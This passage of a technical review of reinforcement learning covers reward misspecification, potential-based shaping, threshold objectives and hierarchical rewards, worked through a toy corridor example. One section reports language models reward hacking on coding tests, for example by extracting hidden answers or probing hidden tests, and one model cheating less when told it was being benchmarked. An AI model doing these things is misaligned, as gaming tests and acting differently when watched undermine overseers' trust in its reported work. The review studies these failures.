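| Value within ε, if the agent acts optimally after leaving the region | ε / (1 − γ) |
| Expected reward within ε_R and discounted outcome probabilities within ε_T | (ε_R + nε_T) / (1 − γ)² |
| Probability of ending in each state after each number of steps within τ, in tasks with a goal | τγn / (1 − γ)² |

A further condition requires a single averaged model to describe every state in a region closely.

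The value condition gives a bound of the same form as the one for IHOMP's options once they have settled. Merging adds nothing to this bound, because all the loss comes from imperfect options. But a single option must be nearly optimal from every state in its region, because the upper level's input does not show where in the region the agent is. If the options also lack the features to tell the states apart, the loss returns. In {B, C}, an option that cannot distinguish the cells takes 4 steps from B at best, while the optimal option takes 2, so the loss is 2, as before.

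The two kinds of abstraction may depend on each other. In the experiments in *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015), options and merged states improved planning only when used together.

A designer can also start with the options and then decide which states to merge. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, proved exactly when a planner can simulate sequences of options correctly from a compressed state. The compressed state must predict whether each option can start and where it will end as accurately as the full state does.

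In the corridor, A and B meet this condition. "Go right until C" can start in either cell and always ends in C, and "go up until G" can start in neither. B and C do not meet it, because "go right until C" can start in B but not in C. With single moves, A and B would not meet it either, because "right" leads to a different cell from each. Merging two cells can therefore be safe with options even when it would distort a step-by-step model. However, the condition doesn't require equal rewards. The total reward for reaching C is −2 from A and −1 from B, and the planner has to use an average.

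Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris trained a network to find such compressed states. In one test, a four-legged robot in a maze had eight options for moving a fixed distance in different directions. The robot's full state had 29 numbers, but the compressed state mainly kept its position and body orientation. An agent that planned with this model learned faster than two established methods that model single actions.

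In Pinball, the network received images and encoded the ball's position but little about its velocity. The planner did not need the velocity because the options were hand-built controllers that moved the ball a fixed distance and handled its velocity. IHOMP's options for Pinball, by contrast, had included velocity among their five features.

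## Why wrong rewards make planning fail

An agent with perfect features can still fail if its reward is wrong. Suppose the corridor agent can recognise every cell, so its feature gap is 0. To speed up learning by rewarding progress, the designer adds 1.5 to the reward for each step that ends in D, the last cell before the goal. Such a step now gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and all other rewards stay the same.

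The agent can collect this bonus more than once, because going right in D leaves it in D.

| Behaviour | Steps that end in D | Specified return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at every step | 2 on average | 5 | 2 |
| Go straight to G | 1 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Go to D and stay until time runs out | 98 | 47 | −100 |

The best policy for the specified reward is to stay in D, so the reward gap is 6 − (−100) = 106. Researchers call behaviour that raises the specified return while lowering the intended return reward hacking. An agent that begins by tossing coins may first learn to walk straight to G, which improves both returns, and only later discover that staying in D gives a higher specified return. Its intended return then rises from 2 to 6 before falling to −100. Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern in some of their experiments. Giving the agent a clock would hardly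 help, because it would wait in D until the last step and then enter G, for a specified return of 55.5 and an intended return of −90.

The specified reward is correct on three of the four steps of the straight route and 1.5 too high on the fourth. This error is harmless if the agent takes that step once, but it adds up if the agent stays in D and collects the bonus repeatedly. Each step otherwise gives a reward of −1, so the agent gains by waiting in D if the bonus is larger than 1, but not if it is 1 or less. Over a whole episode, the bonus adds 1.5 to the return for going straight to G and 147 to the return for staying. The difference of 145.5 outweighs the 106 by which the straight route is really better.

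An agent that doesn't look as far ahead would avoid the trap. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in D is worth about 5 and leaving is worth 9, so the agent leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth about 31, so it stays.

### What a bounded error can cost

If the designer knows that the reward is nowhere off by more than e, the loss is limited. Write J(π) for the intended return of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its specified return. The two rewards differ by at most e on each step, so for every policy

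| J(π) − Ĵ(π) | ≤ e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

Let π_F again be the best representable policy for the intended reward and π_R the best one for the specified reward. Then

J(π_F) ≤ Ĵ(π_F) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π_R) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π_R) + 2e/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps apply the limit just derived. The middle step holds because no representable policy has a higher specified return than π_R. The reward gap is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ) for any choice of features.

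An error of e in the specified reward can make an agent lose 2e on every step. Suppose the agent chooses once between two activities that go on forever, one worth 2e per step and the other worth nothing. If the specified reward is e too low for the first and e too high for the second, both appear to be worth e per step, and the agent may pick the second.

Singh and Yee's bound for errors in value estimates, 2γe/(1 − γ), looks almost the same, but it is much weaker for the same percentage error because their e is an error in a whole return, while here it is an error in a single reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ). Rewards that are off by at most 0.05, or 5% of their range, can then cause a loss of at most a tenth of that maximum, for any γ. At γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, so a 5% error in the value estimates is an error of 5. Singh and Yee's bound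 is then 990, although no policy can lose more than 100.

The corridor has no discounting, so the limit of 100 steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). With e = 1.5, the bound is 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 300. The bonus is never negative, so the specified return is never below the intended one, and the first step of the argument needs no allowance for error. This halves the bound to 150, compared with the actual loss of 106.

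### Errors that are small on average

Developers often learn a reward from data instead of writing it down, as in RLHF. They can then measure the reward model's average error on examples like those it was trained on, but usually not its worst error.

Suppose a learned reward for the corridor is right except for going right in D, where it is 1.5 too high. People who know the way to G rarely make this move, so it may account for only one in 10,000 steps in the training data. The average error on that data is then 0.00015. The best policy for the learned reward still goes to D and stays there. Its return is 45.5 under the learned reward and −100 under the intended one. It goes right in D on 97 of its 100 steps, so the average error on its steps is 1.455, or 9,700 times the average on the training data.

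Optimisation is what makes the difference. The agent searches for behaviour with a high learned reward, and a step that the model overrates is attractive for that very reason. The earlier bound can allow for this if the data cover enough. Let δ be the average error on the data, and suppose that no policy takes any step more than C times as often as it occurs there, with later steps counting for less, as in the return. The average error on a policy's own steps is then at most Cδ, and the same argument as before limits the loss to

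2Cδ / (1 − γ)

In this example C is at least 9,700. To make it small, the developer needs data on bad behaviour as well as good.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret. If the data include every possible step, a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be extremely low when some steps are rare. For any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model to reach that level and still make a bad policy optimal. As in the corridor, this happens when the data rarely contain the steps that the bad policy takes.

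Researchers have found that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty helps keep the agent close to behaviour that the reward model scores reliably, but a weak penalty may still allow a small change in behaviour that the reward model scores far too highly.

A later theoretical paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), identifies an error that more data of the same kind would not remove. The error can arise when rewards are learned from comparisons that reflect how promising a situation is as well as its immediate reward. The paper illustrates this with three states. State 1 gives no reward, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability ε. State 2 gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to state 3, which gives a reward of M and returns the agent to state 1. In states 1 and 2, the agent can also choose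 to stay.

With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, one round takes 12 steps on average and earns 9, or 0.75 per step. The learned reward that best fits the comparisons equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. If we set state 1 to 0, state 2 gets 7.5 and state 3 gets 9.25. Under this learned reward, going round earns about 1.4 per step and staying in state 2 earns 7.5. The best policy for the learned reward therefore stays in state 2 forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step. The paper proves that this happens whenever M is above a threshold, about 1.12 for ε = 0.1.

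The bonus in D has the same fault. D is valuable only because it leads to G, but the designer rewarded being there as if it were a goal in itself.

People can help find such errors by judging the behaviour that the current reward encourages. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a designer's faulty reward and corrects it with people's preferences. They compare runs of a reference policy with runs of the policy that is best for the reward as repaired so far. In the corridor, a person would soon have to compare a run that reaches G with one that waits in D, and their preference for reaching G would count against the bonus. The paper proves that the method's total regret is within a constant factor of the bound for an earlier method, which searches for the most informative pair of policies to compare. The proof assumes that the reference policy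 and the best policy for the repaired reward might both still be optimal given the data so far, and that comparing them is nearly as informative as the best possible comparison.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The designer of the corridor wanted a shaping reward, which would guide the agent without changing what it should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses have this property in every task. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

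F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal, but that any other bonus that depends on the agent's moves can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

To prove the first part, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

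The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. If the potentials are bounded and γ is less than 1, the last remaining term shrinks to zero and the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the order of the policies. This also holds for agents with poor features, because the policies they can represent are a subset of all policies.

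The second part is easiest to see without discounting. If every route between the same two states earned the same total bonus, the designer could fix a starting state and define Φ(s) as the total bonus on the way from there to s. Each step's bonus would then be the difference between two potentials, as the formula requires. So if a bonus does not have this form, two routes between the same states must have different totals. Say the first route earns Δ more than the second. In a task where the second route is really better by Δ/2, the bonus makes the first look better by Δ/2, and the agent takes the wrong one.

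Without discounting, any route that returns to its starting point must therefore earn a total bonus of zero. The bonus in D fails this requirement because moving from D back to D earns 1.5. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of this kind. In one, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

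A safe bonus for the corridor can be based on the distance to the goal. Let Φ be minus the number of moves still needed to reach G, so Φ is −4 in A, −3 in B, −2 in C, −1 in D and 0 in G. Each move that brings the agent closer earns a bonus of 1, and a move that leaves it in place earns no bonus.

| Move | Intended reward | Designer's bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
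| B to C | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to D | −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| D to G | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Staying in D | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Staying in A, B or C | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Going straight to G now has a specified return of 6 + 4 = 10, and staying in D has −100 + 3 = −97. The agent also gets useful feedback sooner. A forward move from A, B or C gives a total reward of 0 and a wasted move gives −1, so the agent can tell them apart after one step, before reaching G.

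Because of the time limit, not all runs earn the same total bonus. A run that reaches G earns exactly 4, but one that runs out of time in D earns 3. To make the totals equal, the potential must have the same value wherever an episode ends, so the designer would have to add 1 when time runs out in D, 2 in C, and so on. Without this correction, the returns shift by slightly different amounts, but the differences are far too small to change the best policy here.

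A bonus that fails the test is not always harmful. A bonus of 1 in D would also fail, but it leaves the best policy in this corridor unchanged. The second part of Ng and colleagues' result applies to a designer who knows nothing about the task and needs a guarantee for every possible set of rewards and transitions. Under the first part, a potential-based bonus adds no error, but it also preserves any error already in the reward. If the designer had made the original bonus in D part of the basic reward, potential-based shaping would only have helped the agent learn to stay there.

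### Reward hacking in current language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software, and commonly reward them when their code passes automated tests. Developers intend to reward working code, but the reward they specify is for passing the tests. The intended and specified rewards usually agree, though a model can pass by finding the answer somewhere or exploiting a flaw in the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that evaluations can have similar loopholes and models may have learned to exploit them during training.

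METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Using its standard test setup, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

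METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
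| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags covered reward hacking and other misbehaviour.

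Cheating rates now differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures from early December 2026 with further results from the same test reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
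|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates describe how models behave after training, so they are only indirect evidence that the training reward was wrong. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Gui gave models hard software problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover them, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. But a model might also search simply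 because it does not know that the answer is out of reach.

What agents learn about the scoring while they work also affects whether they cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting cheats did little to prevent cheating, since most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

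A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often in ordinary use. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

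## What options can and cannot do about wrong rewards

The claim that skills can repair a wrong reward rests on one algorithm and one experiment. In their 2016 soccer paper, Mankowitz and colleagues introduced SARiCoS (Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills), which differs from ordinary training in two ways. The agent chooses among skills whose boldness it can adjust, and it maximises the probability that its total reward reaches a threshold, whereas an ordinary agent maximises its average return. If SARiCoS does better than an ordinary agent, either difference could be the reason.

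### Aiming for a threshold

The objective comes from Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*. They give the example of a driver on the way to the airport, who cares less about the average travel time than about catching the plane. If W is the total reward in an episode and β is the threshold, the agent maximises

P(W ≥ β)

The best action may then depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. In a two-step problem by Xu and Mannor, the first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. On the second step, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that gives +1 or −2, again with equal probability. The aim is a total of at least 0. Always playing safe and always gambling each succeed half the time. An agent that plays safe after +1 and gambles after −1 succeeds 75% of the time.

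However, this agent's average total is −0.25, while always playing safe averages 0. If the designer wants a high average, replacing a correct reward with a threshold therefore introduces a reward error.

Xu and Mannor add the agent's running total to the state so that the agent can act on it. They then set every reward to 0 except at the end of the episode, when the agent receives 1 if its total is at least β. The expected return in this new problem is the probability of reaching the threshold, so ordinary methods apply. However, adding the total makes the state space much larger. With whole-number rewards between −K and K and episodes of T steps, the total can take about 2TK values, which turns the corridor's five cells into about 9,000 states. Xu and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every instance probably doesn't exist. Their algorithm is practical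 when the rewards are small whole numbers.

SARiCoS combines this objective with skills. Each skill has a risk parameter, such as how hard a striker kicks the ball when dribbling. If z is the state including the running total, σ a skill and y its risk parameter, the policy has two parts:

μ(σ, y | z) = μ(σ | z) · μ(y | σ, z)

In SARiCoS, the agent first picks a skill and then draws a value for its risk parameter. A policy gradient method trains both parts, changing the risk parameters in larger steps than the choice of skill. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that SARiCoS converges to a local optimum, but that optimum could be a bad one. The main achievement of SARiCoS was escaping a bad local optimum, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

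### The soccer experiment

In the experiment, a striker had 150 time steps to score against a goalkeeper. It could choose among three ready-made skills: moving to the ball, dribbling towards the goal, and shooting. The reward was designed around common soccer tactics. The striker earned a little for moving to the ball, for dribbling outside the penalty box and for shooting when close. It lost some reward for dribbling inside the box or shooting from far away. At every step it also received a positive reward if its team was ahead and a negative one if the team was level or behind.

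The researchers set the threshold to 1 and trained the agent three times, for 20,000 episodes each. They compared it with a standard agent that maximised expected return. The table gives averages over 100 test episodes.

| | Threshold agent, losing 0–1 | Expected-return agent, losing 0–1 | Threshold agent, winning 1–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 74.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 1.0 | 47.0 | 90.3 |
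| Average reward | 6.3 | −0.3 | 3.9 |
| Average length in steps | 70.0 | 107.3 | 142.3 |

When losing, the threshold agent kicked the ball hard near the halfway line and more gently as it approached the goal. This was risky, and the goalkeeper caught the ball about 21 times in 100 episodes. The expected-return agent dribbled for a while and then stood on the ball, collecting the small reward for moving to it. Because the team was behind, the agent also lost reward at every step, and the small rewards were not enough to bring its total up to 1. These rewards were therefore worthless to the threshold agent unless it also scored.

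Both agents chose among the same three skills, so having skills cannot explain the gap between them. The main difference was the objective, though Mankowitz and colleagues do not specify whether the expected-return agent also learned how hard to dribble, which might account for part of the gap. Testing the skills themselves would require a third agent that pursued the threshold with single actions. The skills probably did make the threshold easier to learn from, because an agent that never reaches it gets 0 in every episode and learns nothing, and a striker with a ready-made shot is much more likely to score by luck than one that must discover shooting.

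The experiment also does not show that the reward was wrong. As noted earlier, the expected-return agent's low score on that same reward points to a learning error. The threshold helped because it removed the small rewards that had trapped this agent.

In the winning scenario, the agent could reach the threshold without scoring because its total rose at every step while the team was ahead. The striker dribbled slowly until the total passed 1, then stood on the ball and let time run out. This is sensible for a team protecting a lead, but it would have been a failure if the designer had wanted more goals, and the threshold would have given the agent no reason to do better.

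### The Bottomless Pit test

In the 2017 version of the paper, Mankowitz and colleagues renamed the algorithm SAP (Situationally Aware oPtions) and added a test of feature errors. An agent had to get from one room to another around a wall and a pit while wind pushed it east at varying speeds. Each option moved north, south, east or west with the same fixed probabilities everywhere. ASAP, the earlier method that learns options and their regions together, had found two options, but if the agent started near the bottom of the wall, the wind forced it into the pit.

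SAP kept these options and added an adjustable push to their eastward moves. It learned to hold the agent back in the first region and to drive it forward in the second. Over 1,000 test episodes, SAP's agent reached the goal 132 times on average, compared with 13 for ASAP's.

The size of the push depended on the agent's coordinates, their squares and its running total, whereas ASAP's options ignored the agent's position within a region. SAP therefore had more features for choosing its movements, a new kind of movement and a new objective. Any of these could have produced the improvement, and a designer could have added the features without a threshold. Even with all three changes, the agent failed in about 87% of episodes.

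Mankowitz and colleagues considered the objection that ordinary training could produce the same time-dependent behaviour in soccer if the designer reshaped the reward or added the time to the state. They replied that reshaping is subjective and cannot be done in a general way, and that adding time is computationally inefficient. But their own method makes very similar changes, adding the running total of reward to the state and replacing the reward with a 0 or 1 at the end. The designer also has to choose the threshold by judging how much reward good behaviour should earn.

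### Thresholds and a reward that really is wrong

In the corridor where the reward wrongly includes a bonus for steps that end in D, a threshold can at most produce a tie.

| Behaviour | Specified return | Reaches 6? | Reaches 10? | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to G | 7.5 | yes | no | 6 |
| Wait in D for five steps, then enter G | 10 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Stay in D until time runs out | 47 | yes | yes | −100 |

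With a threshold of 6, all three behaviours succeed every time, so the agent has no reason to prefer going straight to G. With a threshold of 10, going straight to G fails. An agent that tracks its running total can wait just long enough and then leave, but staying in D counts as an equal success. No threshold favours the straight route, because staying in D earns more and so passes every threshold the straight route does.

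A tie can still be useful if the agent has already learned to go straight to G. If it maximises the expected return, it can gain another 39.5 by staying in D, and further training may lead it to do so. With a threshold of 6, it already succeeds every time, so it gains nothing by changing. The threshold has an effect similar to stopping training early, but it only preserves what the agent has learned. An agent that learned to stay in D first would have no reason to leave.

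Thresholds can correct one kind of reward error, in which bad behaviour usually gets a low return but occasionally gets a huge one. Suppose that, instead of the bonus, a faulty sensor gives a reward of 20,000 in one out of every 100 episodes that the agent spends in D. The specified return for staying there averages 200 − 100 = 100, so an agent that maximises the expected return stays. But staying reaches a total of 6 only 1% of the time, while going straight to G always does, so a threshold of 6 selects the right behaviour. The designer has to know roughly what return good behaviour gets in order to choose this threshold. An agent with single actions could pursue the same threshold, so the correction doesn't require options.

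### Options that leave no room for the wrong behaviour

Options can protect against a wrong reward more simply, by preventing the behavior that exploits it. The soccer experiment did not test this. Suppose a designer gives the corridor agent only two options, "go right until C" and "go up until G", and each runs to completion. The agent then cannot stay in D, so the faulty bonus does no harm. The bonus raises the specified return to 7.5 but leaves the intended return at 6.

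This works because the designer has put knowledge of good behaviour into the options, and the agent cannot override it. If the designer adds the single moves back so that the agent can solve other tasks, the agent can stay in D again. The protection also disappears if the options are trained on the faulty reward, as IHOMP would do with an option for C and D. If that option's policy can distinguish the two cells, it learns to stay in D, because from C staying there is worth 49 and leaving is worth 9.5.

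Fixed options can exclude good behaviour as well as bad. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent with finer control could learn to open it.

### A wrong reward inside the hierarchy

Many hierarchies train their lower level on a separate subgoal reward, which can be wrong even if the reward for the whole task is right. Suppose the corridor has its intended reward and the agent recognises every cell. A new action takes the agent from A through a side door to a new cell, E, which is ten steps from G. The agent can leave the first two cells by entering C or E. The designer trains an option to leave them as quickly as possible, with a subgoal reward of −1 per step.

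From A, the side door takes one step and the route to C takes two, so the option learns to use the side door. The whole journey then takes 11 steps, for a return of −1 instead of 6. The upper level cannot recover this loss of 7 if the option is its only way out of A. Training has succeeded at both levels, because the option is the fastest way out and the upper level gets the highest return it can with that option.

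Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* uses the term "pseudo-reward" to make this distinction. In MAXQ, a hierarchical method, the designer defines each subtask by its stopping states, the actions or smaller subtasks available to it, and a pseudo-reward for each stopping state. The pseudo-reward is usually 0 for states that achieve the subgoal and negative for the others. In one example, a taxi in a grid of 25 squares has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Both subtasks use a smaller one for driving to a given place, which doesn't depend on whether the taxi is carrying anyone.

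A set of policies is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. It is hierarchically optimal if it achieves the highest return the hierarchy allows on the whole task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains the difference with a room that has two exits. A recursively optimal policy takes the nearest exit, while a hierarchically optimal one takes the exit that minimises the total travel time. In the corridor with the side door, the recursively optimal policy gets a return of −1 and the hierarchically optimal one gets 6.

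*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. Longer training would therefore not correct the choice of exit, but a better pseudo-reward would. In the corridor, the option changes its route if the pseudo-reward for E is lower than the one for C by more than 1. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small, since the total penalty would be 1.5 for the side door and 2 for the route to C.

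Recursive optimality lets the agent reuse a subtask in more situations, because a subtask that ignores what happens afterwards depends on less information. If the goal moved next to E, an option trained to prefer C would be wrong, but the option for leaving quickly would happen to be right. According to the tutorial, a MAXQ designer can choose between recursive and hierarchical optimality for each subtask by giving it information about the final destination where that matters.

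IHOMP avoids the problem because its exit rewards include the estimated value of the next state. Since C is worth 8 and E is worth 0, the option for A and B would leave through C.

### Subtasks that keep the task's reward

An agent may need options before it has good estimates of those values. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed subtasks for this situation. The option collects the task's own rewards until it stops after K steps, so it maximises the expected value of

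r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹ [ r_K + z(s_K) ]

Here z is the estimated value of the state where the option stops, plus a bonus if that state has a particular feature, such as being a doorway. Without the bonus, the subtask would be roughly the same as the main task.

Sutton and colleagues first tested this in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step in a marked area of the first room gave −1. One option took the shortest path to the hallway, which ran through the marked area, while the reward-respecting option went around it. The researchers then gave a planner accurate models of the single moves and of one of the two options.

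Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option. With the shortest-path option, it was slower than with single moves alone, because the planner had to consider an option that was rarely useful. The planner still found the best policy in every case, since it could use single moves instead. The poor subgoal reward therefore increased computing time but did not reduce the final return. In the corridor with the side door, a poor subgoal reward did reduce the return, because the agent had no other way out of A.

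The option's behaviour depended on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 1, it avoided the penalties. With 10, the result was in between, although planning remained fast. With 100, it took the shortest path again, and the advantage disappeared. Discounting helps explain this. At γ = 0.99, delaying a bonus of 100 by one step reduces its value by about 1, which equals the penalty for a step through the marked area. In the corridor, which has no discounting, an option with a bonus for stopping in E would use the side door only if the bonus exceeded 7, the loss from going that way.

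The second test used four rooms, where each move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Sutton and colleagues compared four kinds of options:

- reward-respecting options for reaching each of the four hallways;
- shortest-path options for the same hallways;
- eigenoptions, which ignore the reward and follow the layout of the environment;
- options from the option-critic method, which learns them directly from the task's reward.

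Planning was fastest with the first kind, followed by the others in the order listed. Planning with single moves alone was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of all four, though Sutton and colleagues think this difference may not be meaningful.

The option-critic results show that the right reward is not enough to produce good options. The learned options reached the goal reliably from the start, but many of them behaved almost at random in places the agent seldom visited. The method also gave no bonus for making options different from each other, so it rarely found four that were distinct and useful.

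A reward-respecting option inherits any error in the task's reward. In the corridor with the faulty bonus, it would collect 0.5 for every step in D and could learn to stay there. Reward-respecting subtasks prevent the hierarchy from adding a new error, but they don't correct one that is already in the reward.

### Writing a separate reward for each level

Sometimes a reward is wrong because its form cannot express what the designer wants. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences about how an agent performs a task, such as "keep away from the stool while you are fetching an egg". A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot always express such a preference, because the same position near the stool may be acceptable when the agent is fetching an apple.

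They therefore define two rewards. The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state, the current option and the action, so it can reflect preferences about how the agent carries out an option. The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous option, the state and the next option, so it can reflect preferences about the order of options. They prove that this pair can express every preference that a single reward for states and actions can, and some that a single reward cannot.

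In this method, a person describes the task and the preferences, and a language model writes the rewards as code. The system discards code that does not run, trains an agent on each remaining reward, and keeps only the agents that still complete the task. It adds the new rewards to the task's own reward, so they do not have to describe the whole task.

Qian and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o, an older model, write 24 candidate rewards for each setting. The table shows how many of the agents that completed the task also got the highest possible combined score for the task and the preferences.

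| Task | Preferences | Task reward only | Added single-level reward | Added two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue mission | Finish one type of supply before starting another; avoid danger zones while carrying supplies | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between the two; avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

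There were few agents. For the rescue mission, the percentages appear to correspond to 9 of 13 agents with two-level rewards and 1 of 8 with single-level rewards.

Thirty people also watched videos of the rescue and salad agents and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. The average overall rating for the rescue mission was 4.64 with two-level rewards and 3.46 with single-level ones. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. That preference depends on whether the agent is carrying something, which the state already includes.

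In the rescue and sink tasks, the single-level reward lacked information about which object the agent had handled before. Adding that object to the state would have let it express the preferred order too. The corridor policy without features had a similar problem, except that the policy lacked the information rather than the reward. In the salad task, by contrast, the single-level reward could have expressed the preference, but the code had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one candidate got this right. The hierarchy made the right reward easier to write, and a stronger language model might need less of this help.

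The comparison was not entirely even, because the prompt for two-level rewards described each level's preferences separately, while the other prompt combined them. Qian and colleagues supplied the options in advance and left learning the options and their rewards together for future work.

### When people can judge only short pieces

Two-level rewards still depend on someone knowing what the agent should do. People may be unable to judge a long task reliably as a whole, which makes a wrong reward hard to detect. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to follow and correct an agent's decisions if the agent describes them as meaningful skills, such as "reach the stairs", rather than as forces on its joints.

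Yan and Lipton analyse this mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a long task into a sequence of goals, and the agent pursues each goal for a fixed number of steps. For an essay, the upper level chooses the arguments and the lower level writes them out. A person can assess the list of arguments or the text of one argument, but not the entire essay at once.

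In the first version of the problem, people give numerical ratings. The lower level receives these ratings, plus a bonus κ if it has reached its goal at the end of its allotted steps. The bonus has to be large because a well-written passage that argues the wrong point can spoil the rest of the essay. If there are H₁ goals with H₂ steps each, and each step is rated between 0 and 1, Yan and Lipton set κ to at least 2H₁H₂. With ten goals of ten steps each, that minimum is 200, twice the highest possible total rating for the whole task.

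In the results of Sutton and colleagues, the option became a shortest-path option when the bonus was 100. Here, even such a large bonus gives the agent no reason to hurry, because the bonus always arrives at the same time. The agent still prefers the highest-rated way of reaching the goal.

Yan and Lipton proved that ratings of the short pieces are then enough. The total loss during learning is at most about the sum of the losses on the separate goals, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Errors in different parts therefore add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

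The result changes if people only compare two pieces and choose the better one, as they often do when training language models. Comparing two versions of the same argument shows which is better written, but not whether the essay should have made a different argument. Yan and Lipton proved that, for this reason, no number of low-level comparisons is enough in general, so people also have to compare plans.

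To compare two plans, a person has to imagine how well the agent would carry them out. Yan and Lipton consider two possibilities:

| What the person assumes about the lower level | Order of the error after N₁ comparisons of plans and N₂ of short pieces | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It performs as it does now | 1/√N₁ + 1/√N₂ | The person has to keep track of the agent's current abilities |
| It performs perfectly | 1/√N₁ + 1/N₂^(1/4) | The agent may not be able to carry out the preferred plan |

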